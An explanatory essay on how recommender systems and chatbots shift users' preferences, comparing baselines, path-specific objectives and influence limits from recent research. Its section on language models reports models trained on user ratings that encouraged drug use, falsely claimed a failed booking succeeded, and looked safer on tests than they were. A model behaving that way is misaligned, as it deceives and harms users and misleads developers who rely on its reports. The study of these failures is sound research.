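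For preferences, this would catch a recommendation to join an online group that changes someone's politics over the following year. But designers would have to predict the person's preferences over that year, which is much harder than predicting the path of a vase. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect simulator of their gridworlds to calculate the results of inaction, and no such simulator exists for people.

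The paper also describes a case that the stepwise baseline gets wrong. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a day of silence from a companion chatbot would make a lonely user miss it and become more attached to it, the chatbot could increase the user's attachment by the same amount without a penalty.

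### A move from 5 to 8

A small example shows how much these baselines can differ. A person's interest in a topic starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Without the system, it would fall by a third of a point per step, whatever its current level, and reach 4 after three steps. With the system, it rises by one point per step and reaches 8 in the same time.

| Step | With the system | Natural path | Gap from initial preferences | Gap from natural path | Gap from skipping the last action |
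|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.67 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 7 | 4.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |

The last column uses the stepwise baseline. At step 2, for instance, the baseline starts from the person's actual position of 6. Without the system's latest action, the person would have drifted to 5.67. The action moves them to 7 instead, so the gap is 1.33.

By the end, the gap is 3 from the initial baseline and 4 from the natural one. The initial baseline understates the system's effect because it leaves out the fall that the system prevented. If the person would have drifted up to 7 without the system, the initial baseline would have overstated the effect as 3 instead of 1. It also rewards interference because, in the original example, a system that held the person at 5 would have a gap of 0, although it kept them a point above their natural path, while a system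 with no effect would have a gap of 1.

With the stepwise baseline, each step departs from the baseline by only 1.33 points. A designer who tolerated up to 1.5 points per step would allow every step, and the person would end up 4 points from where they would have been without the system. Applying the same tolerance to the gap from the natural path would stop the system at step 2, when the gap reaches 2.67. The per-step limit in *Constructive Alignment* compares whole paths in this way, so it would catch the cumulative shift.

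Penalizing every departure, however small, closes this particular loophole, because the three stepwise differences add up to 4, the full distance from the natural path. But suppose the person then stays at 8 without further encouragement, while the natural path stays at 4. Over the next ten steps, a penalty on the distance from the natural path adds another 40 points, while a stepwise penalty adds nothing. The system can keep gaining extra engagement from the new taste after the stepwise penalties have stopped. This is how influence outweighed a single penalty in Bob's case once the horizon was long enough.

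The stepwise baseline stops penalizing a change once it has happened. This prevents offsetting by removing the reason to undo the change, but it also means a lasting change can bring the system more reward than penalty. Simulating the future helps only if the penalty grows with the number of steps over which the system will gain from the change. A stepwise baseline therefore suits a task with a one-off reward, such as rescuing the vase, better than it suits a recommender that receives reward from every click.

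### Random slates in place of a fully informed user

Designers of a recommender still need something to stand in for inaction. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues asked what it would mean for preferences to change "naturally". As an ideal, they imagined an "omniscient" user who could reach all content directly, take it all in and fully control how their own preferences develop.

The idea makes sense because a recommender influences people largely by controlling what they see. Someone who sees a small, skewed selection may mistake it for the full range and adjust their tastes to fit, as the simulated users in the 2022 experiment did. A small selection couldn't mislead someone who had already seen everything. If that person's preferences were the baseline, a recommender would be penalized for changes that depended on hiding the alternatives, but it could still introduce people to things they would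 have chosen with full information.

The omniscient user of the 2022 paper doesn't exist, so no platform can collect data on one. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues discusses a related idea from philosophy, the ideal observer, whom Richard Brandt described as "fully informed and vividly imaginative, impartial, in a calm frame of mind". Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state. The omniscient user is a less demanding ideal, but it may not be demanding enough, because knowing all the content doesn't make a person calm or impartial. A compulsive gambler who could survey every video ever made might still choose the ones about betting.

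Carroll and colleagues used random slates as a practical substitute. A random recommender doesn't react to the user, so it can't steer anyone towards the tastes that produce the most engagement. On average, its slates also contain each kind of content in proportion to its share of the catalogue.

But seeing a random sample is very different from surveying everything. Suppose one item in 10,000 is a kind of music that a certain listener would love. The omniscient user would know about it from the start, but a listener shown 1,000 random slates of ten items each would still have a 37% chance of never coming across it.

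A random feed still influences users' preferences, because people respond to whatever they see. The simulated users' preferences shifted a long way under random feeds. The direction of such a shift depends partly on what the catalogue contains. If spammers double the number of posts on a minor topic, a random feed will show roughly twice as much of it, and the "natural" preferences estimated from that feed may shift too.

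The definition of influence in the 2024 paper also covers random policies. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the reward does not depend on preferences.

### Chronological feeds and earlier systems

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. It is a more familiar stand-in for inaction than a random feed, and it gives users more control because they choose the accounts. With this baseline, the penalty excludes preference changes that those accounts would have caused and counts the extra effect of ranking. However, a chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and users may have found many of the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations.

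The choice of default can even reverse whether a system counts as influencing its users. In another example from the 2024 paper, a recommender must show either news or clickbait, and clickbait leaves users disillusioned with its recommendations. Carroll and colleagues treat news as inaction because they expect a recommender based on upvotes to show it by default, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". Under this default, a clickbait feed influences users. If the default were clickbait, the news feed would count as influence instead, because it would keep users from becoming disillusioned.

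The easiest baseline to estimate is the system a platform already uses, because the platform has logs of how people behave with it. This baseline is useful for checking whether an update will change people more than the current version does. But it permits any influence the current version already has, and it can let influence build up from one release to the next. Suppose users would be at 4 on the scale without any recommender, and each release leaves them one point higher than the last. The fifth release leaves them at 9, but comparing each release with the previous one shows a gap of only 1.

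### Human counterparts

Some products are supposed to change what people want. Good teaching should give pupils new interests, so a tutoring system that left their preferences at the inaction baseline would be disappointing. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education, and says that the appropriate baseline depends on cultural and developmental context.

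This baseline permits about as much influence as people already accept from someone in that role, and anything beyond it is penalized. If the penalty applies in both directions, it also penalizes a system that leaves its pupils less interested than a tutor would have. Designers may want to discourage excessive influence without requiring a minimum amount, which makes it important to distinguish, as Krakovna and colleagues do, between measures that penalize every difference and measures that penalize only losses.

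Designers would still have to choose which human to compare the system with. An inspiring tutor would set a very different baseline from a dull one, and the human counterpart of a shopping assistant might be a salesperson on commission. AI systems also operate at a different scale. Pupils normally have many different tutors, who influence them in different ways. If one system influenced each of ten million pupils as much as a good tutor would, the change in each pupil might stay within the baseline even though all their preferences shifted in the same direction.

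To see how much the choice matters, suppose a tutor would have raised the person's interest from 5 to 7, and with full information they would have reached 9.

| Baseline | Baseline position after three steps | Gap if the system moves the person to 8 | Gap if the system has no effect (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Inaction | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Human tutor | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Fully informed person | 9 | 1 | 5 |

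Comparing against initial preferences or inaction favours the system that has no effect, while comparing against the tutor or the fully informed person favours the system that moves someone 4 points from their natural path.

### When the natural path is harmful

Using inaction as the baseline assumes that the preferences people would otherwise develop are acceptable. Suppose a man's urge to gamble is at 5 and would rise to 8 over the next year. A support app that helps him by keeping it at 5 would be penalized for the 3-point difference, while a betting app that didn't affect the rise would receive no penalty.

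*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges this limitation. It says a no-intervention baseline is appropriate for limiting manipulation but insufficient when people's existing paths contain structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, intervention may be needed to preserve people's agency. The paper also notes that public health programmes already treat preferences for smoking and drug use as legitimate targets for change, because addiction and misinformation help form them.

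With discrimination, the harmful influence may come from everyone around the person. Suppose a girl's interest in engineering would fall from 5 to 2 because her teachers and relatives think it isn't for girls. A careers chatbot that kept her interest at 5 would have a gap of 3, like the gambling support app. Under the inaction baseline, the chatbot's encouragement counts as influence, while discouragement from her teachers and relatives counts as part of her natural development.

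In both cases, we would want the system to interfere. With initial preferences as the baseline, the support app and the careers chatbot each have a gap of 0. Offsetting can be desirable too. If a system has made someone more violent, bringing them back to their natural path repairs the damage, although formally it is the same as putting the vase back on the belt. Interference and offsetting are failures only if the change that the system prevents or undoes was acceptable, and we can't determine that from the size of the gap.

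Designers could make exceptions, for example by comparing a gambling support app's influence on users with that of a human addiction counsellor. But someone would have to decide which preference changes are harmful enough to qualify. Most people would include compulsive gambling, but they would disagree about a religious conversion or growing sympathy for a radical party. A platform with the authority to classify such changes as harmful could use that authority to justify a great deal of influence over its users.

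Mathematics can't settle these disagreements. Bob's case and the personal trainer app's have identical numbers, so if we condemn the first influence and approve of the second, any single objective will give the wrong answer in one of them, as Carroll and colleagues point out. Designers have to distinguish the cases themselves, and one way is to choose a baseline. Using initial preferences gives authority to the person's earlier self. Using a human counterpart relies on the customs of a profession, and using an idealized user relies on someone's view of what better judgement would be. Using inaction isn't neutral either, because it accepts whatever family, advertisers and rival apps would have led the person to want.

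## Judging a system by the preferences people would have had

Designers can also replace the engagement score with one based on baseline preferences, rating everything the system does by what the person would have wanted without it. Changing the person's tastes then doesn't raise the system's score. The penalized score that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 becomes this kind of score if designers give the penalty for natural preferences a weight of 1 and drop the other penalty, because the engagement term then cancels out.

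A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes a hypothetical site that suggests five posts one after another. A user who doesn't click on a suggestion leaves. The user clicks on a cat post 50% of the time. A panda post has only a 40% chance of a click, but anyone who clicks on one comes to love pandas and clicks on every panda post after that. Five panda posts get 2 clicks on average and five cat posts get about 0.97, so a system that maximizes clicks shows pandas. If the designers instead predict clicks from the user's original tastes, every panda post has a 40% chance, so the predicted average for five falls to about 0.66 clicks and the system shows cats.

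### Cutting the path through preferences

The formal version of this idea uses causal influence diagrams, which draw a system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world as nodes joined by arrows of cause and effect. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses them to define an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over some part of the world if being able to set that part independently would change how well it could score. This requires a path of arrows from the decision, through that part, to the reward. In a recommender that maximizes clicks, one such path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks.

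Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this analysis into a way of training systems. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along paths the designers have approved:

1. Designers divide the world into a "delicate" part and a robust part. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since there may be no acceptable ranking of them for a company to write down.
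2. They draw the diagram and remove every arrow through which the system's actions could affect the delicate part, including indirect routes through the robust part.
3. They choose a default way of acting and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it. This estimate is the natural distribution.
4. They score each action by the reward it would earn if the robust part responded as usual and the delicate part followed the natural distribution.

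Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make the estimate in step 3. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. If that isn't possible, designers can use a rule of thumb for how the delicate part usually changes, or hold it fixed at a recorded value. If the estimate depends on what the system does, even indirectly, the incentive comes back.

The paper illustrates the result with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing them gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason,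 it takes the short path.

A penalty on change can lead a system to stop people from changing, as when the agent pushed the sushi off the belt. A path-specific objective gives the system no reason to do this, because the system gains nothing from keeping the delicate part as it is. But it also gives the system no reason to avoid changing that part by accident. The method starts afresh from the current situation at each decision, much like the stepwise baseline, so any accidental change becomes part of the new starting point.

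### Stability, and a simulation without it

Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues call preferences stable when this is true, and compare them to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically even when pulled in many directions.

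Their own recommender experiment has no such stability. It used the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which seeing a topic makes users more interested in it, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then changed the score that population-based training used to pick the best recommenders, so that it rated recommendations by users' estimated natural preferences.

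All three ways of estimating those preferences slowed the drift in what users wanted. Simulating a trusted policy, which here made random recommendations, worked slightly better than the other two. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed at a similar rate, and training took less than 15% longer.

But preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed each user the same topics. An earlier remedy from Krueger and colleagues, which keeps moving recommenders to different groups of users, reduced drift at first by slowing down learning, then increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

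A system can influence people a great deal without having any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalizing. A recommender that only tries to match this user's existing tastes will radicalize them anyway. The same by-product explanation came up in the debate over whether real platforms had learned to make people extreme.

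After Armstrong and Gorman's criticism, one of the *Agent Incentives* researchers agreed that a system without a control incentive may still influence people as a side effect. The researchers had added the word "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues included side effects in their definition of an influence incentive. By that definition, a system trained on a path-specific objective can have an influence incentive but no instrumental control incentive. A designer who reports that a product has "no incentive to influence users" should say which kind of incentive they mean.

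The wider definition seems better for protecting users, who are affected either way, while the narrower one is more useful for diagnosing what training rewards. If a system has an instrumental control incentive, more capable versions of it will probably get better at changing people. Accidental influence won't necessarily grow in the same way, but it did grow with accuracy in the simulation, so capability can make side effects worse too.

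### Predicting people who never existed

Counterfactual scores also depend on predictions that are hard to check. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game whose AI system chooses opponents for new players and earns money when they buy weapons. It can match a novice against a stronger player with a longsword, or against one with a flashy sword that costs more and works no better. A novice who loses to the flashy sword overrates it and buys it. If the match is scored by the novice's original opinion, that the two swords are equally good, the system predicts that the novice will buy the cheaper one, so it gains nothing from the manipulative match.

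If the flashy weapon is a mace instead of a sword, a novice who loses to it overrates maces and also starts to learn how to use one. In the system's data, everyone who has learned mace skills also overrates maces. To calculate the counterfactual score, the system has to predict what someone with mace skills and the original opinion of maces would buy, but its data includes no such person.

Two models fit the data equally well. In one, the inflated opinion causes the purchase, and the counterfactual score works as intended. In the other, the new skills cause it, so the system predicts that the novice will buy the mace whatever their opinion of it and keeps pushing maces. More data may include a few people with the missing combination, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system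 might then base its treatment of all users on what this artist did.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that, for effects lasting more than one step, no experiment on users can identify the path-specific effect without further assumptions. A platform can randomly withhold a post from some users, but it can't show people the post, let everything else follow from their having seen it, and keep their opinions as they would have been without it. Designers can calculate the effect in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts people's responses.

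### A model with changing rewards

Even with perfect predictions, designers have to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues (2024) study this choice using a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, meaning everything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

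Any version of the person can rate any step, including steps that happen after the person has changed. This lets us represent the original Bob's objection to conspiracy content even at times when the changed Bob would enjoy it. If no single policy is best according to every version the person could become, the paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous. *Constructive Alignment* similarly concludes that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

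The paper's definition of influence compares how θ is likely to change under a policy with how it would change if the system always did nothing.

Write *xₜ* for what happens at step *t*, and *R(θ, xₜ)* for the reward that version θ of the person gives it. Three of the paper's objectives are the expected values of these sums:

*real-time reward = Σₜ R(θₜ, xₜ)*

*initial reward = Σₜ R(θ₀, xₜ)*

*natural shifts reward = Σₜ Σₖ P(θₜ = k under inaction) × R(k, xₜ)*

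In the last formula, *k* runs over every possible version of the person. Suppose that without the system, a listener would have a 60% chance of still loving jazz next year and a 40% chance of having moved on to folk. The natural shifts objective then rates a song played next year at 0.6 times the jazz lover's rating plus 0.4 times the folk lover's, regardless of what the listener actually comes to like. The initial-reward objective would use only the jazz lover's rating.

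Real-time reward can favor influencing a person even if they would prefer, both before and after the influence, that the system do nothing. Scoring by initial or natural preferences can avoid this flaw. In another of the paper's examples, a person in their original state gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. In the altered state, they give 25 and 20. Over ten steps, constant influence earns 180 by real-time reward and constant inaction earns 50, because the person gives higher ratings in the altered state. Under initial or natural preferences, constant influence earns 0 and constant inaction earns 50.

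### Derek becomes a poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike being a poet once he lived as one.

The paper sets his rating of life as a poet, after the change, at −10 per step. For illustration, suppose that the ambitious Derek gives each step as a poet +10 and each step of his present life 0, and that he makes the first rating before his feelings change. If the assistant does nothing, he stays ambitious, so his initial and natural preferences are the same. Over ten steps:

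| Scored by | Assistant keeps him a poet | Assistant does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (or initial) preferences | 100 | 0 |
| Preferences at the time | −80 | 0 |

An assistant scored by natural preferences therefore makes Derek a poet and keeps encouraging him for as long as it runs. This drives him away from the preferences the designers use to score it. The score rewards the assistant for Derek being a poet, and his change of mind is a side effect that the score doesn't reward.

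The paper's dehydration example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is less plausible, has the same structure. A person wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than they aim for, so they drink one, which gives a reward of −1. An assistant scored by their initial preferences can make them anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. They then drink two, which scores a perfect 0 by their original preferences but −5 by their new ones.

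We could defend the assistant that helps Derek by pointing out that he said he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. A friend who helped him start might be taking him at his word. Carroll and colleagues reply that it seems wrong to lead someone into constant unhappiness for a goal they no longer have. The assistant's endless encouragement strengthens their case, because a good friend might help Derek start but would surely stop pushing once he had tried being a poet and hated it.

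Mixing in current preferences, as the 2022 penalty does, doesn't reliably help. With equal weights and these illustrative numbers, each later step as a poet scores (−10 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 3.3, so the penalized assistant also makes Derek a poet. To prevent this over a long horizon, the combined penalty weight must be below one half. But preventing the conspiracy influence on Bob at every horizon takes a weight of at least one half, so no single weight handles both cases. This conflict depends on the numbers. If the ambitious Derek rated a poet's life at 5, the assistant would leave him alone at any weight below two thirds.

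Derek might also object to being turned into someone who hates his own life, but the formalism can't directly represent this objection because each version of a person can rate only actions and situations, not changes from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending it to allow such meta-preferences.

### How far ahead the system looks

Shortening the optimization horizon seems a much simpler remedy. A "myopic" system, which optimizes only for the next reward, can't gain from changing preferences now to earn more reward later. It would show cats, since 50% is higher than 40%, and it would leave the original Bob alone. But it would still encourage Derek, because the ambitious Derek approves immediately.

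Some influence is rewarded within a single step. In the paper's example of news and clickbait, clickbait gets more engagement than news before users become disillusioned. Suppose, for illustration, a trusting user gives clickbait 3 points and news 2, and a disillusioned user gives clickbait 1.

| Steps | Always clickbait | Always news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 | 20 |

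A longer horizon helps here because disillusionment lowers later rewards. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Scoring by natural preferences makes things worse because, with news as the default, the natural user never becomes disillusioned and keeps giving clickbait 3 points. Over ten steps clickbait scores 30 and news 20, and clickbait stays ahead however long the horizon is.

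Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening the horizon: it makes more kinds of influence possible, gives influence more time to increase reward, and can reveal downsides that a shorter horizon would miss. One of their constructed examples shows all three. With a one-step horizon, the system can't influence the person. With horizons of 2 to 5 steps, it can, but influence isn't the best choice. Influence is the best choice from 6 to 15 steps, but not from 16 on, because the altered person's rewards keep falling. A platform that lengthens its horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore make encouraging addiction the best choice for its system.

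It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible video, shows the video with the highest prediction, and regularly retrains on the results. It never plans a sequence of videos, but each round of retraining improves the policy given how the recommender will behave later in the session. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. In 2016, YouTube was optimizing session watch time one recommendation at a time. Prediction errors, changing users and the filtering of recommendations all weaken the result in practice, and nobody has established by how much.

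### How the objectives compare

Carroll and colleagues worked out the optimal policies for each objective and labelled them using their own judgement, which they invite readers to dispute. The table gives their labels for people who start in their original state. "Final reward" scores the whole interaction by the preferences the person has at the end.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Personal trainer | Dehydration |
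|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | undesirable | desirable | desirable | hard to assess | mostly desirable |
| Final reward | undesirable | undesirable | desirable | hard to assess | mostly desirable |
| Initial reward | desirable | undesirable | undesirable | mostly desirable | hard to assess |
| Natural shifts | desirable | undesirable | undesirable | mostly desirable | hard to assess |
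| Myopic reward | desirable | undesirable | undesirable | mostly desirable | undesirable |

Real-time reward has the fewest bad verdicts, but this is weak evidence of how often it would fail in practice, since the researchers invented the examples to expose particular faults. The rows for initial reward and natural shifts are identical because none of the people in the examples would have changed without the system. The examples therefore don't test the main advantage of using natural preferences, which is accounting for changes that would have happened anyway.

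Final reward leads to a strange policy for Derek, in which the assistant encourages him at every step except the last, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to rate the whole period highly. The paper also considers two stricter objectives that get no "undesirable" verdicts, mostly because a system following them does nothing.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Developers face the same choice of objective when they train chatbots on people's ratings, although they rarely describe it that way. Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to these objectives under simplifying assumptions. If annotators rate a reply after reading it, training resembles optimizing final reward, because the reply may already have changed their minds. If we treat each reply as a single step, the same training is myopic. Training on the sum of a user's ratings throughout a conversation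 resembles optimizing real-time reward. Training a chatbot in long simulated conversations to satisfy what the user wanted at the outset optimizes initial reward.

Short horizons did not prevent manipulation in language model experiments by Williams and Carroll, whose simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that initially behaved well in almost all of the settings. Within a few rounds of training on simulated ratings, it was encouraging drug use and violence among users who rated such encouragement highly.

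Counterfactual scoring would help in some of their settings but not others:

- Users who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking, acted on the model's first reply, and those who went ahead gave later replies higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks. Its reward came through the user's decision, which is the kind of path that a path-specific objective cuts.
- In the therapy conversations, users already wanted encouragement when they arrived. Scoring the model by their natural preferences would reward the same harmful replies.
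- When a flight booking failed, the model learned to claim that it had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error. A path-specific objective would remove this gain only if designers treated users' beliefs as delicate, as well as their preferences, and chose honest reporting as the default.

Williams and Carroll found that continued safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Filtering worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

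More recent work suggests that repeated training on user feedback is a practical concern. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) notes that developers repeatedly retrain many models on new batches of user feedback, and that OpenAI had disclosed problems with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The paper shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model spread false information. Retraining may also lengthen the horizon over which a chatbot influences users, even if it is trained one reply at a time. If developers choose a feedback signal partly because it predicts whether people will come back, as Meta's researchers did, the chatbot may gradually learn what keeps people coming back.

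*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that learns each user's preferences might slowly shift what the user wants in a commercially or politically useful direction and then appear to be serving the user's own wishes. The paper calls this "preference laundering". A counterfactual score would guard against it only if developers kept the baseline separate from the preferences the model was learning.

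Tests of finished models can measure attempts to manipulate as well as their results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures a model's "propensity" (how often it uses manipulative techniques) separately from its "efficacy" (how far it changes what people believe and do). Cutting the path through preferences might lower a model's propensity, but its efficacy could stay high if what it says for other reasons happens to change people's minds.

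## Hard limits on how far a system may move someone

A system penalized for influencing people will still change someone's preferences if the reward it gains exceeds the penalty. Designers can instead forbid policies that influence people too much, regardless of the reward they would earn, and let the system choose among the rest. Carroll and colleagues proposed two rules of this kind in 2024, and *Constructive Alignment* proposes another.

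### The same path as under inaction

The strictest rule is what Carroll and colleagues call constrained real-time reward. The system maximizes real-time reward, but only over policies that meet this condition:

*P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under the policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … under inaction)*

As in the Dynamic Reward MDP, θₜ is the version of the person at step *t*. Every possible path of preferences must be exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Scoring by the person's current preferences is then much safer, because the system can't gain by altering them.

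Under this rule, a recommender could pick the better of two jazz records if neither would affect the listener's taste. It couldn't play a record that raised the listener's chance of moving on to folk from 40% to 41%. Comparing whole paths is also stricter than comparing the odds at each step. Suppose that without the system, half the listeners would love jazz and the other half would love folk, each for two years. A system that made everyone switch after the first year would leave the split at half and half in both years, but the rule would forbid it because nobody would have switched without the system.

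This fixes two cases that counterfactual scoring got wrong, because the assistant now leaves Derek alone and the recommender shows news instead of clickbait. But with news as the default, both policies amount to doing nothing, and the system also does nothing in the Bob, personal trainer and dehydration cases.

One reason is that exact equality leaves no room for small effects. Another is that θ covers much more than tastes. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast, and someone who learns that a train is cancelled no longer wants to go to the station. Carroll and colleagues think that changes like these generally shouldn't count, but point out that current techniques for learning preferences don't reliably distinguish them from changes in taste. If designers applied the rule to the preferences those techniques learn, it could forbid an assistant from serving breakfast.

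The rule also forbids influence that most people would welcome, such as the gambling support app's. Designers could never confirm from data that a policy complies, because an experiment can show that two distributions differ by less than some margin but not that they are identical. Someone would therefore have to decide how large a difference to tolerate.

### A veto for every version of the person

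The other 2024 rule, ParetoUD, permits influence if every version of the person approves of the result. Write *EU(θ, policy)* for the total reward that version θ would expect to give the whole run, including the parts that other versions live through. A policy is "unambiguously desirable", the UD in the name, if

*EU(θ, policy) ≥ EU(θ, inaction) for every reachable θ*

A version is reachable if at least one available policy gives it some chance of occurring. The system must choose a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is rated higher by one version and at least as high by all the others.

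ParetoUD never weighs one version of a person's ratings against another's. Multiplying all the altered Bob's ratings by 100 would not change which policies pass. The rule therefore avoids one of the contested assumptions behind real-time reward, that different versions of a person rate on the same scale.

The drawback is that every reachable version of a person gets a veto. The original Bob prefers no conspiracy content to any amount of it, so the system has to do nothing. The tired woman with the personal trainer app can also veto a nudge that she would later be glad of.

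Even a version of the user that only manipulation could produce has a veto. Suppose the system could show Bob a useful article on checking sources, but could also turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would hate the article. The conspiracy theorist's rating counts against showing it, even if the system never creates him. A more capable system can turn people into more kinds of person, so it may face more vetoes. Designers could also include a version that nobody can become, such as a fully informed self, but this would add another veto.

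### Taylor, stuck between two careers

ParetoUD does permit influence when all the versions agree that inaction is worst. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system can convince Taylor to pursue either career or leave Taylor stuck. The stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, and each of the other two versions prefers their own, but all three rate staying stuck lowest. With some illustrative numbers:

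| Version of Taylor | Become a cook | Become a teacher | Stay stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cook | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Both careers pass, because every version rates them above 0. Inaction passes too, but it isn't Pareto efficient, since all three versions prefer either career. The system therefore has to influence Taylor, but the rule doesn't determine which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the system could divide the gains fairly among the versions using methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

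The outcome depends on how much the cook and the teacher dislike each other's work. If each rated the other's career at −20 instead of 3, each would veto it. Tossing a fair coin wouldn't help, because each would expect an average of −5, and no biased coin would satisfy both. The system would have to leave Taylor stuck, even though the stuck Taylor is the only version who exists when the system chooses and would prefer either career to staying stuck.

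If the cook and the teacher each rated the other's career at −1, the system still couldn't pick a career outright, but the rule would allow a fair coin toss, because each would expect a rating of 4.5. The rule uses expected ratings, so it guarantees only that no version will be worse off on average than under inaction.

ParetoUD can also permit influence that looks bad. In the dehydration example, it lets the assistant make someone anxious about drinking too little, because every version of the person rates the result at least as highly as inaction. But the anxious person ends up much less satisfied than if the assistant had left them alone. The rule permits this because it compares policies only by how each version rates them, not by how satisfied the person ends up under each policy.

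### Why inaction always passes

*Constructive Alignment* criticizes ParetoUD for recommending inaction too often. It says inaction always passes because it "leaves reward unchanged by construction", which could be read to mean that people's preferences don't change when the system does nothing.

A person's preferences can change without a recommender, as when a jazz lover moves on to folk. Inaction satisfies the rule however those preferences change, because the rule compares the policy with inaction, and when the policy is inaction, both sides of the inequality are the same number.

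The rule limits how badly a policy can turn out, by any version's ratings, compared with inaction. It doesn't protect people from having their preferences changed, though someone who misreads it might expect that. Taylor's preferences change under both of the policies that ParetoUD selects. A system that wasted people's time without affecting their preferences would fail.

### A budget for influence

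The bounded-influence rule in *Constructive Alignment* allows a limited amount of change. The system tries to increase an estimate of the person's well-being, and this rule is one of several conditions on how it may do so. At each step, designers compare the person's average preferences under the system's policy with the average under a baseline policy:

*gap(t) = d(average θₜ under the policy, average θₜ under the baseline)*

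Here *d* is some measure of distance, and the averages are over all the ways things might turn out. A policy is admissible only if

*gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B*

*gap(t) ≤ δ at every step*

where *B* is the total budget and δ is the ceiling for each step.

In the earlier example of a move from 5 to 8, the gaps from the natural path use up 8 points of the budget in the first three steps. If the person then stays at 8 and the natural path stays at 4, each further step uses 4 more, and a budget of 40 runs out at step 11. Over a longer horizon, the system could cause this change and stay within the budget only by later undoing the change, which brings back the problem of offsetting.

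So the budget *B* means little without the number of steps. A budget of 40 allows an average gap of 4 over ten steps but only 0.04 over a thousand. The ceiling is also needed because the budget alone would allow a gap of 40 for a single step.

### Two opposite shifts that cancel out

Suppose that under the baseline everyone would stay at 0 on a left-right political scale. A system moves each person to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The average is still 0, so every gap is 0, and the policy passes even if designers set both *B* and δ to zero. It would also pass if the system moved people to +100 or −100. A platform could therefore split a moderate public into two hostile camps without using any of its budget.

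A more sophisticated distance wouldn't fix this, because the formula takes the average first. For preferences modelled as probabilities of choosing each option, *Constructive Alignment* suggests measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which can compare whole distributions. Suppose an undecided person would have voted at random, and a system makes them either certain to vote left or certain to vote right, with equal chance. Their average probabilities are still 50% and 50%, so the distance is zero.

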